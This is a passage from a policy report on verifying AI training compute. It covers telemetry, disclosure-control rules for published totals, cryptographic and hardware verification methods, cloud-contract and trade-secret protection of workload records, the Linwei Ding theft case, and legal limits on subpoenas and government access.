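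Even with linked totals, a regulator would miss a customer that rents through companies with no visible connection to it. It could also miss a run whose parts hardly communicate, for example if a developer trained the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and merged them at the end. Seferis and Fist describe this as their method's one failure case and say that nobody had tested it at the scale of the largest models. A high total gives the regulator grounds to ask whether a large run took place but doesn't prove it, because the customer may have trained several smaller models.

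### Why totals over a few customers expose them

The regulator can keep each customer's figure secret, but if it publishes totals across customers or passes them to other agencies, those totals can still reveal roughly how much one customer used. Suppose three customers used 60, 35 and 5 units of computing, and the regulator publishes the total of 100. The customer that used 35 can subtract its own use and learn that its larger rival used at most 65 units, which is only 5 more than the actual figure.

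Statistical agencies have dealt with this for decades, because a few large companies dominate many industries. One of their standard tests is the p% rule. A total is unsafe to publish if

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The left side is the combined contribution of all but the two largest contributors, which is also the error in the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest. Here it is 5. If the agency sets p at 10, the right side is 6 and the total is unsafe to publish. If it sets p at 5, the right side is 3 and the agency can publish. The test uses the second-largest contributor's estimate because that contributor can subtract the most from the total, so if its estimate is poor, every other contributor's will be too. A simpler rule that requires at least three contributors would have allowed the agency to publish this total.

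The p% rule assumes that each contributor knows only its own figure, which is often false in this industry. If the customer at 35 is also the operator that rents chips to the customer at 5, it knows both figures and can subtract them from the total to find that the remaining customer used exactly 60. Before applying the test, a regulator should treat everything an operator knows about its customers as part of the operator's own contribution. It also has to match customers across operators to identify the largest contributors, so someone has to see the individual figures before anyone can safely publish the total.

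*Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting statistics, concentrates on withholding unsafe totals. A reader who has the national total and every region but one can recover the missing region by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold other figures as well. According to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its main census of jobs and wages, which covers more than 10 million workplaces. Perhaps a dozen customers train the largest models, so a table by region or by quarter would be mostly blank.

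Comparing monthly totals can reveal a customer's usage even when each total is safe on its own. Suppose five customers use 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 units in June, for a total of 150. In July the customer using 30 units finishes its run and the others' usage stays the same, so the total falls to 120. Both totals pass the p% rule with p at 10, but anyone who knows whose run ended can subtract July's total from June's and learn that the customer used 30 units. Real usage fluctuates, which makes the estimate less exact, but a large training run would still stand out.

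The regulator can publish yearly instead of monthly, or round its figures. Rounded to the nearest 50, the two totals become 150 and 100, and the true drop could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator also has to watch what others publish. Webb and colleagues note that 54 bodies own parts of the jobs data and can each publish separately, so someone could combine a federal table with one state's release to undo the protection on another state's data. Similarly, someone could subtract an operator's published figures from a national computing total.

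### Why random noise doesn't solve this

Differential privacy is a newer technique that several US agencies have adopted for data about people. The agency adds a random amount to each figure before publishing it, so that readers can't tell whether any one person's record was in the data. More precisely, for any two data sets that differ in a single record, the probability of any published result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Unlike the p% rule, this guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows, and it lets the agency track how much protection each release uses up.

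The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contributor. In a common version, its average size is the largest possible contribution divided by ε. For the three customers, with a maximum of 60 and ε at 1, the average error would be 60 on a true total of 100, and more than a third of the time the error would be larger. Reducing the average error to 5 would take an ε of 12, which lets the probabilities differ by a factor of about 160,000 and so protects almost nothing. With 10,000 customers using 30 units each, the same noise would change the total by only 0.02% on average.

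Webb and colleagues give a similar example from the jobs data. Disneyland employs about 36,000 people in Orange County, California, and enough noise to hide it would make the region's employment figures meaningless. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) explores a solution in which larger records get weaker privacy guarantees. But *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) finds that such methods can easily fail when the largest record is several orders of magnitude bigger than the others. Compute operators' customers also vary widely in size, from startups renting one server to developers renting tens of thousands of chips. These methods would also give the least protection to the largest customers, whose figures rivals most want.

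Webb and colleagues propose instead to prevent anyone from estimating a business's figures too precisely. Everyone knows that Disneyland exists, so there's no point in hiding whether it is in the data. The margin of uncertainty would grow with size, but less than proportionally, and they favor a version based on square roots. For example, suppose two values should be hard to tell apart if their square roots differ by 1 or less. A customer with a value of 60 could then pass for one at 46 or 76, and a customer at 5 for one at 2 or 10.

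This fits AI computing much better, since the names of the large developers are public and only their usage is secret. But it still can't make a precise total safe when there are only three customers. To keep readers from telling 60 from 76, the total has to be uncertain by about 15 units. That might be acceptable for a yearly chart of national computing, but not for checking a threshold.

### What only raw records can answer

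After a serious incident, investigators ask questions that nobody anticipated. If a model helped someone attack a hospital in May, they may want to know which account trained it the previous autumn, whether the customer retrained it later, and who copied the weights. They can't learn any of this from a half-yearly FLOP total, which doesn't even show whether the customer ran one large job or four smaller ones. The operator can't reconstruct the details once it has deleted the job history and access logs.

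Raw records also let someone check the summaries, since an operator may apply the formula wrongly, forget a cluster, or lie. The definitions may change too, for instance if a legislature decides to count reinforcement learning toward a threshold. A regulator can't then recalculate an old total without the records behind it.

But raw records can be false. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on counters that nobody has tampered with. Monfared and colleagues suggest sending a chip a calculation and timing its reply, since a busy chip answers more slowly. They present this as a useful signal, not proof, and the test uses computing time and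 power that the customer has paid for.

A simpler defense is to compare records from different sources. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari checked the chip's reported power against a plug-in meter at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of a fixed amount for the rest of the machine. The same comparison should work for a data center, using the electricity company's meter. An operator that left half of the 40,000 chips out of its report would have to explain up to 21 megawatts of extra demand. To hide those chips properly, it would need to falsify its invoices, power readings and network logs so that they all agreed.

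Storage isn't much of an obstacle to keeping raw telemetry. The 2.8 trillion readings from the hypothetical run, at four bytes each, would take up about 11 terabytes, less than one checkpoint of the model.

### Summaries first, raw records on a trigger

The best arrangement is therefore tiered, with the regulator routinely receiving summaries and the operator keeping the raw records, which it opens only when something specific happens. Heim and colleagues suggest a version of this in which regulators could request high-level usage data, while detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach to verifying where chips are, starting with cheap remote checks and adding visits when an anomaly appears.

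| Regulator's question | Routine summary | What would open the raw records |
|---|---|---|
| How are computing and electricity use changing? | Yearly national totals, after disclosure checks | Nothing |
| Did a customer pass a FLOP threshold? | Half-yearly total per customer, linked across operators; average utilization if the invoice doesn't settle it | An undeclared total above the threshold, or totals that don't match the invoices or power use |
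| Is a customer's declaration true? | A label from the operator's classifier: training, inference or other | Repeated conflict between label and declaration that the customer can't explain |
| What happened before an incident? | Customer's identity only | A serious incident that investigators trace to a model or an account |

The triggers for opening a customer's records need to be specific. If one "training" label were enough, the classifier's false alarms would expose the records of dozens of innocent customers. The regulator should first ask the customer for an explanation, then ask the operator to run the classifier over a longer period, and only then look at the readings. Even then it should see only that customer's records, for stated dates, and only the types relevant to the question, which for a check of a FLOP total would not include file names.

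Some checks should also be random, because an operator that knows which events lead to an inspection can produce summaries that never cause one. If the regulator opened the records behind a random 2% of reports, an operator that falsified two reports a year for each of ten customers would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one of those reports checked that year. That may be enough to deter a large public company, if the penalties are serious. Random checks would also open the records of some customers who have done nothing wrong, so inspectors should work at the operator's premises and take no copies away.

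The arrangement is weakest when the operator and the developer are the same company, because that company both writes the summaries and keeps the only records anyone could check them against. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these cases. The regulator could also require such a company to deposit sealed copies of its raw records with an independent custodian during the training run, unless cryptographic checks can show that nobody has altered the records since they were made.

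## Proving facts about a training run without handing over the record

When an operator discloses its raw records, the regulator needs to know that they are the ones the operator wrote at the time. The operator can prove this without showing the records to anyone beforehand. Other methods prove a fact about a training run without disclosing the record at all. They vary greatly in the resources they need, and some are far from working on a large run.

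### Fingerprinting the logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes, that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. An operator can therefore give the regulator the fingerprint of today's logs. An inspector who asks for the logs next year can hash them and check that the result matches the fingerprint the regulator holds.

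If the operator made a single fingerprint of the whole log, it would have to disclose the whole log to prove any fact about it. A Merkle tree avoids this. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, uses one for data sets and checkpoints. The operator hashes each record separately, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one is left, called the root. The hypothetical 40,000-chip run would produce 86.4 million records if each covered one chip for one hour, and the tree would have 27 levels. To disclose one record, the operator would provide it along with 27 other hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. The inspector could then recompute the path to the root without seeing any other record.

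A fingerprint doesn't hide a record whose contents are easy to guess. If an invoice line contained only the number of chips, a rival could hash every number from 1 to 100,000 in under a second and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, but the regulator still learns when the operator made each deposit.

All this takes little computing, and operators could start now. One processor core can hash about a gigabyte a second, so it could hash the run's 11 terabytes of telemetry in about three hours.

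A matching hash shows only that the log hasn't changed since the operator deposited the hash. If an operator halves every utilization figure before hashing, the false log will still match. Frequent deposits make this kind of falsification riskier, because the operator has to commit to the false figures before it knows which records an inspector will request. With a single deposit after 90 days, a company that had just crossed a threshold could rewrite the whole log before hashing it.

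### Re-running pieces of the training

To test whether a log describes real training, an inspector can repeat some of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for this, named after a DeepMind language model. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it.
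2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. It gives the regulator only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the recorded hashes. The developer has to match each one to a transcript.
4. The developer loads the real transcript onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks it against the hashes, re-runs short stretches of training and compares each result with the next checkpoint.

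Small rounding differences in the hardware mean the results never match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The regulator learns whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules, but doesn't see the data or weights.

Large runs are easy to detect by sampling chips because they occupy many chips for a long time. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine only about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to enforce a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. This would give them a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice that size within 30 days of its end. For a limit the size of GPT-3's training run, they would need to examine 24,300.

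Re-running the training takes more computing. If the 90-day run consists of 2,160 one-hour segments and the inspectors repeat 20 of them, they use less than 1% of the original computing, but that is still 800,000 chip-hours, or 33 days on a neutral cluster of 1,000 chips. They would have an 88% chance of catching a developer that falsified 10% of the segments, but only an 18% chance if it falsified 1%.

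The developer would also need about 30 petabytes to store a checkpoint for every hour. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this storage by having the developer commit to a batch of checkpoints before a public random number determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can then delete the checkpoints not needed for those segments. The total number of checks should not be fixed in advance, since after the last one the developer would know that the rest of its run would not be checked.

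The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers have already defeated earlier schemes with fake transcripts. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit's 2023 proposal would require every run to start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate, and would have developers deposit hashes of their data before training. Depositing hashes in advance is hard with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training. This gap is bigger now than in 2023 because developers rely on reinforcement learning much more.

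*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that is closer to practical use. It fingerprints the weights at every update, adds the result to a signed chain of hashes, and occasionally repeats an update. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest took up to 1.19 times as long to train and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The same slowdown would add 17 days to the 90-day run. The signing software runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the software's behavior or copy its code, which is a strong assumption about a company with billions of dollars at stake.

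*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The method divides the work into blocks of layers and steps and stores only the values at the edges of each block, so a verifier can recompute any block from them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this adds 11–36% to training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the method stores 179–304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

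A transcript also needs evidence that it matches what the machines did. If the chips' firmware can't provide it, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data passing between servers. These samples would be more sensitive than ordinary network logs, so they should go only to the neutral cluster.

### Signed measurements from protected hardware

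Confidential computing keeps a job hidden while it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this works for finished models. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read. The hardware hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a statement called an attestation. The owner of the data or weights checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the approved program's.

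For a compute rule, the approved program could include a small meter that adds up the job's operations and signs either the total or only a statement that it is below 10^26. The regulator would review the meter's code once and then look for its hash in each attestation. Heim and colleagues hope that such services will eventually let customers prove finer details, such as the type of data they trained on.

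An attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip and produced a particular output. It reveals that output, the program's hash and usually which chips took part. Encryption doesn't hide power draw or the size and timing of network messages from the operator, so the techniques Jiang and colleagues used to reconstruct how a job was split might still work.

Protected hardware also limits what a regulator can learn. It switches off performance counters because they could leak information about the job, so an operator would lose much of the telemetry it needs to measure utilization or classify workloads. The operator would have to rely on the attested meter, the invoice and power readings.

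Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, and Xia and colleagues describe it as fast, but the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers neither training nor the links between chips. A 40,000-chip run depends on those links, so the technology is much more ready for a single server than for a frontier training run.

Its security is also imperfect. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas on mainstream processors and have found low-cost ways to defeat Nvidia's version. Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as outside the scope of its protection. This matters because the operator keeps the chips in its own building and may itself be the developer under scrutiny. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave visible damage, which gives inspectors another reason to examine a random sample of chips.

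### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that it ran a training step correctly, the developer first commits to the weights and data, much as it could by publishing a hash of them. It then rewrites the step as equations between whole numbers. The verifier sends random challenges, and a developer whose equations don't hold has almost no chance of answering them all correctly.

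Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of challenge and answer, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. This makes checking quick, but the developer still has to process every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly.

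The largest model for which anyone has proved training steps has 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments, and verification took less than four seconds.

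Xia and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that paper, measured the software again in 2026. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a step on 2,048 tokens of text took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Even at the low end of that range, proving the 90-day run on the same chips would take more than 1,200 years.

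Proofs that cover the training of every weight exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Kaizen as needing about 15 minutes per training iteration for an image network with 10.1 million parameters. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes ZkAudit, which lets a developer prove its training once and later answer auditors' questions about the data and weights. But *zkLLMPoT* lists ZkAudit as taking 328 seconds per iteration for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

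Proofs about finished models are advancing faster. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. Liang and colleagues use this kind of proof to audit the result of training. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on the sum of the times they measured for separate operations. A regulator could use this to check a claim about what a model can do, but not to check how much computing went into the model.

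These systems hide weights and data, but Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the model's architecture, which a frontier developer may want to protect just as much. The software can also be faulty. In one refactored prover, Xia and colleagues found that a proof still passed after the weights were changed.

### An auditor who reads the raw record

An independent auditor can answer most of these questions without new technology. The auditor visits the operator, reads the invoices, logs and power readings, and tells the regulator only whether the run passed the threshold. Bank examiners work on site in a somewhat similar way. Cloud companies already accept outside checks of this sort. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party verified Amazon's claim that its staff can't access customers' data on its Nitro servers.

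An audit might take a few specialists several weeks, which costs very little compared with a frontier run. Auditors can also follow up on something odd, whereas a cryptographic proof covers only a statement written in advance. But the auditor sees everything, and will still remember how one developer splits its models when auditing the next. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the regulator also has reason to doubt a favorable conclusion.

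| Method | Whom the regulator has to trust | Whom the customer has to trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | The operator, to write true logs | The operator, which already holds them | Ready |
| Re-run segments | The neutral cluster, and the firmware or taps that link the transcript to the chips | Whoever runs the neutral cluster | Tested on full training of models with up to 2 billion parameters and on fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model; forgery unsolved |
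| Confidential computing | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the chips | The same parties, and the reviewers of the approved code | On sale for finished models; unproven for frontier training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof software, and whoever supplied the inputs | The proof software | Single fine-tuning steps up to 13 billion parameters |
| Independent auditor | The auditor's competence and independence | The auditor's discretion | Ready, if enough qualified people exist |

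### Proving that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the 40,000-chip run had stopped after 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, it would have used 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer is willing to show that this total is below 10^26 but wants to keep the run's exact size secret. A zero-knowledge proof about the total is easy, though one covering the whole training run is infeasible.

The operator counts in units of 10^20 FLOP, so the threshold T is 1,000,000 and each day's use x is about 13,700. The proof has three steps:

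1. Each day the operator deposits a commitment, C = g^x × h^r. Here g and h are fixed public values and r is a secret random number, which hides x. The operator can't later claim a different x. It makes a deposit for every day of the half-year, including days with no use, so that the deposits don't reveal when the run ended.
2. The regulator multiplies the deposits together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is a commitment to the total, X, which is about 820,000.
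3. From this the regulator calculates a commitment to the gap, T − X. The operator proves that the gap is a number of at most 20 binary digits, by committing to each digit and proving that it is 0 or 1. If X were above T, the gap would be negative. In this arithmetic a negative number wraps around to an enormous one, which doesn't fit in 20 digits.

The operator also has to prove that no daily figure is negative, because otherwise it could cancel out real use with a false entry. A technique called Bulletproofs compresses all these proofs to about a kilobyte. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses it in a joint training system to show that the size of each participant's update lies between two limits.

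The regulator learns only that the total is no higher than the threshold. The law should fix that threshold, because a regulator that could ask about ten thresholds of its choice could narrow the total to about a thousandth of its possible range.

The daily figures could still be false, but an auditor can check a sample of them against the raw logs. To make the full 90-day run of 1.23 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be below the threshold, the operator would have to hide about 19% of the total, for instance by entering zero for 17 days. If the auditor picks 10 of the 90 days after the deposits are in, the chance of picking at least one of those 17 is 89%. If the operator instead understates every day's figure by 19%, any one of the 10 will expose it, as long as the auditor can measure utilization that accurately. The check discloses ten daily figures to the auditor and none to the regulator.

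The same arithmetic works when a customer splits a run among four operators. The regulator multiplies their deposits together. The customer knows its own use and can get the random numbers from each operator, so it can prove that the combined total is below the threshold. No operator learns what the customer rented elsewhere, which removes much of the commercial risk of linking records.

None of this covers chips that the customer never declared. To address this, Shavit proposes an international register that tracks each AI chip from the factory to its owner. This seemed feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023.

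## Confidentiality while the operator holds the records

Even if a regulator accepts proofs and totals, the operator still holds the raw records. The customer's first protection is its contract with the operator. Standard cloud contracts protect a customer's files much better than they protect information about how the customer uses the machines.

### What cloud contracts cover

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares how the three largest American cloud companies treat content, meaning whatever a customer uploads or creates. Amazon doesn't access or use it without the customer's consent, and discloses it only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also commits to helping customers secure their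 content. The August 14, 2026 version of its agreement, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, gives AWS no rights to that content beyond those listed.

Usage data has had weaker confidentiality terms than customer content. The AWS (2020) agreement put it in a separate category, "Service Attributes", which covered usage statistics and the tags customers attach to their machines. Amazon could process these to bill customers, provide support and investigate abuse. It promised to tell customers about government orders for their content, but the clause on Service Attributes contained no such promise.

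Amazon's service terms now also include a promise not to use "Individualized Usage Data", meaning data about the use of one particular account, to compete with the customer's products. Sinnet, the Chinese company that runs Amazon's Beijing region, has a matching clause. Microsoft's standard data-protection addendum has allowed the company for years to process some customer information for its own capacity planning and product strategy.

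The code, data and checkpoints of the 40,000-chip run are content under all these contracts. The invoice, chip telemetry, network records and checkpoint sizes are usage data. A list of data sets can be both. A file containing the list is the developer's content, but the same names appear as folder names in the operator's storage log, which is usage data. Tags can expose information in the same way, and Amazon's documentation warns customers not to put confidential information in them because its billing system and other services can read them.

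A large developer can negotiate the operator's standard terms. At $2 per chip-hour, the 40,000-chip run would cost about $173 million, which gives the developer some bargaining power. It could ask for a clause that makes all records about its jobs confidential, lists the purposes for which the operator may use them, and requires the operator to notify it of any demand for them.

### Whose trade secret a record is

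A contract binds only the companies that signed it. Trade-secret law also reaches outsiders, such as a rival that knowingly buys a stolen log. The US definition, in 18 U.S.C. § 1839, covers business and technical information that meets two conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

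The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar test. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with such information, must have commercial value because it is secret, and must be subject to reasonable steps to protect it. The two laws differ on whose secret it is, which matters when an operator makes records about someone else's work. In the US, the owner is whoever has rightful title to the secret or a license in it, while in the EU, the holder is whoever lawfully controls it.

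An invoice usually reveals both the number of chip-hours, which the customer wants kept secret because a rival could use it to estimate the size of the training run, and the price per chip-hour, which the operator wants kept secret because other customers could use it to bargain. If the developer publishes its training compute, as Meta did for Llama 3, only the price is still secret.

A job schedule can contain secrets of both the customer and the operator. The customer's reservation dates are its secret until the model is released. The operator's full schedule, which covers every customer, shows when capacity will become free and is the operator's secret.

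The customer's claim is weakest for a power trace. The operator records the trace with its own meters, and the customer may never see it, so the operator appears to be the holder under the EU definition. An American customer could argue that it owns the information about its training no matter who recorded it, but it would be unwise to rely on this argument. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets customers who switch cloud companies take metadata that their use generated, except for the operator's trade secrets. That exception gives operators a reason to claim telemetry as their own trade secret.

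A power trace may not be very secret either. Even without the electricity company's readings, an analyst can lawfully estimate a site's total load from satellite images of the cooling equipment. A trace detailed enough to show individual training steps has a stronger claim to confidentiality, because nobody can get that detail from satellite images.

A data set list belongs to the customer alone, and it has the strongest case for trade secret protection of the four. Each data set on it may be public, but both laws can protect a secret combination of known parts, and developers work hard to choose the mixture. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training data, and whatever that summary discloses is no longer secret. A developer would also probably struggle to claim as a trade secret merely that it copied a newspaper's archive, since the main value of hiding that is to avoid a lawsuit.

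Courts look for "reasonable" measures, not perfect ones, and these include ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements, passwords, labels and limits on access. When an operator holds the record, the customer's precautions include the protections it demanded from the operator. A developer weakens its own case if it names folders after their sources and signs a contract with no protection for usage data. Encryption, access logs and a fixed deletion date on the operator's side would help both companies.

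### Operators that build rival models

An operator can learn from its customers' records without stealing anything. Some operators build their own models and also have partnerships with outside developers. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's competition authority have inquired into these partnerships. The commission's staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships can give the cloud company access to sensitive technical and business information.

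Heim and colleagues expect oversight of operators to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to the few companies that can host very large jobs. But those companies are the most likely to be building models themselves. Requiring them to keep more detailed records would also give them more to learn from.

Amazon's promise not to compete using a customer's usage data is worth having but hard to enforce. If a capacity planner mentioned to the operator's own model team that 40,000 chips would become free on May 30, and the team brought its launch forward, the customer would have great difficulty proving the conversation happened, because no document would record it. The promise also covers only "individualized" data, which leaves out totals across customers. Those totals can reveal one customer's use when they include only a few customers.

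The operator therefore has to keep the information away from its model builders in the first place. Investment banks do something similar to separate staff who advise on a merger from those who trade the shares. At a compute operator, this could mean:

- Model-building staff have no access to the systems that hold customers' telemetry, job histories or invoices.
- Capacity planners and repair staff see a code in place of the customer's name.
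- Anyone who has worked with a rival developer's records waits, perhaps for six months, before joining a model team.
- A compliance officer outside both groups reviews the access logs, and each customer's auditor can inspect the entries for its own records.

When an operator also builds models, its senior executives are the weak point, because they decide both how many chips to sell and when to release a model. The operator can limit what they see to capacity and revenue figures, but the head of a cloud business will know roughly what its biggest customer is doing. A developer that can't accept this should rent from a company that doesn't build models. Confidential computing would hide the developer's code and weights from a competing operator, but the operator would still know how much compute it was billing for.

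### Employees who copy records

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019 and later began taking its secrets while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* cites court records showing that he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. He downloaded more in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

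The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. They were the operator's own secrets, not a customer's workload records, but someone who works on such a platform may well be able to access both.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence of this, but he upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

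Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Press reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

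A sentence like this may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on what they take, so operators should put more effort into prevention. Alarms for large downloads are not enough, because material can be taken in small amounts. If Ding spread his 2,000 pages evenly over the year, he took about six a day. Workload records can be even smaller. A list of every job a developer ran in a year, with names, dates and chip-hours, might fit in a one-megabyte file.

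The operator should restrict access according to how revealing a record is. An engineer fixing a server needs its error log for only a few hours, so the permission can expire when the repair is done. Opening a named customer's job history could require a written reason and a second person's approval. The operator can also plant fake job names in the history. If one turns up elsewhere, the operator knows there has been a leak. When an employee resigns, security staff should check which records that person opened over the past year, not just the last week.

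### Subpoenas in civil suits

Suppose a publisher sues the developer of the 40,000-chip run, claiming that it trained on the publisher's archive without permission. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the publisher can subpoena the operator even though the operator isn't a party to the case. The records must be relevant and the burden of producing them proportionate. Trade secrets have no absolute protection, but a judge can protect them by canceling the subpoena, narrowing it or attaching conditions.

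The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents a cloud company from handing over the contents of a customer's files in response to a civil subpoena, but it doesn't prevent disclosure of usage records. The publisher would therefore have to seek the training data from the developer, but it could ask the operator for storage logs showing which folders the job read and when.

Courts usually handle confidentiality with a protective order, which limits who may see the records and how they may use them. A common version has two levels. Records marked "confidential" can go to some of the other side's employees, while those marked "attorneys' eyes only" can go only to its outside lawyers and approved experts. The most sensitive material may stay on an isolated computer, where the experts inspect it in person. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers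 searched training data in a controlled environment that OpenAI set up. OpenAI later objected to producing 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but the court ordered it to hand them over with identifying details removed.

A protective order works reasonably well against a publisher, which has no use for a developer's network settings. It works less well when the opponent is a rival developer, because the rival's experts can't forget what they have read. It also protects the records less once a party files them with the court, since the public has a right of access to court files and the judge must find good reasons to seal each record. In several federal circuits, a grand jury subpoena overrides a protective order.

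European courts can restrict access to documents in trade-secret cases, but they can't limit it to lawyers. The EU Trade Secrets Directive requires them to give access to at least one person from each party as well as its lawyers. The directive doesn't cover copyright suits, which follow each country's own procedure.

An operator usually has at most 14 days to object to a subpoena, so it should have one legal team that handles them all and tells the customer immediately. The team can ask the publisher to seek the information from the developer first. If that fails, it should remove any trace of other customers and produce only an extract that answers the question, such as the dates the job read one folder, rather than the whole storage log. Deleting old records on a regular schedule also helps, but the operator has to suspend the schedule for records that a subpoena covers.

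### What the government can compel

The Stored Communications Act also limits what cloud companies may give the government. Investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of a customer's files. They can obtain the customer's name, session times and means of payment with a subpoena. To get other usage records, they need a court order and must show specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal case.

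A cloud company that serves the public can't simply volunteer a customer's records to the government, although the Act lets it give usage records to anyone else. A regulator therefore can't rely on operators to report voluntarily. It needs the customers' consent or clear legal authority, and a compute law should explicitly authorize the reports. The Act would not cover an operator's records of its own training runs, since those have no customer.

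Lu examines how far the Constitution would let such a law go. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and her argument about it has four main premises:

1. The amendment applies to a company only when it acts as the government's agent. Courts have held that a company that scans for child abuse images for its own reasons is not an agent, even though the law makes it report what it finds. A law that ordered operators to search customers' files could make them agents.
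2. A search occurs when the government intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Encrypting data resembles locking it in a box, which courts have long treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy.
3. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu thinks usage logs and records of purchased computing are like the phone numbers, whereas encrypted content is like the conversation.
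4. Accepting a cloud company's terms doesn't necessarily amount to consent to a search. Courts are divided on this, but none of the three companies' terms says that it will monitor content for the police.

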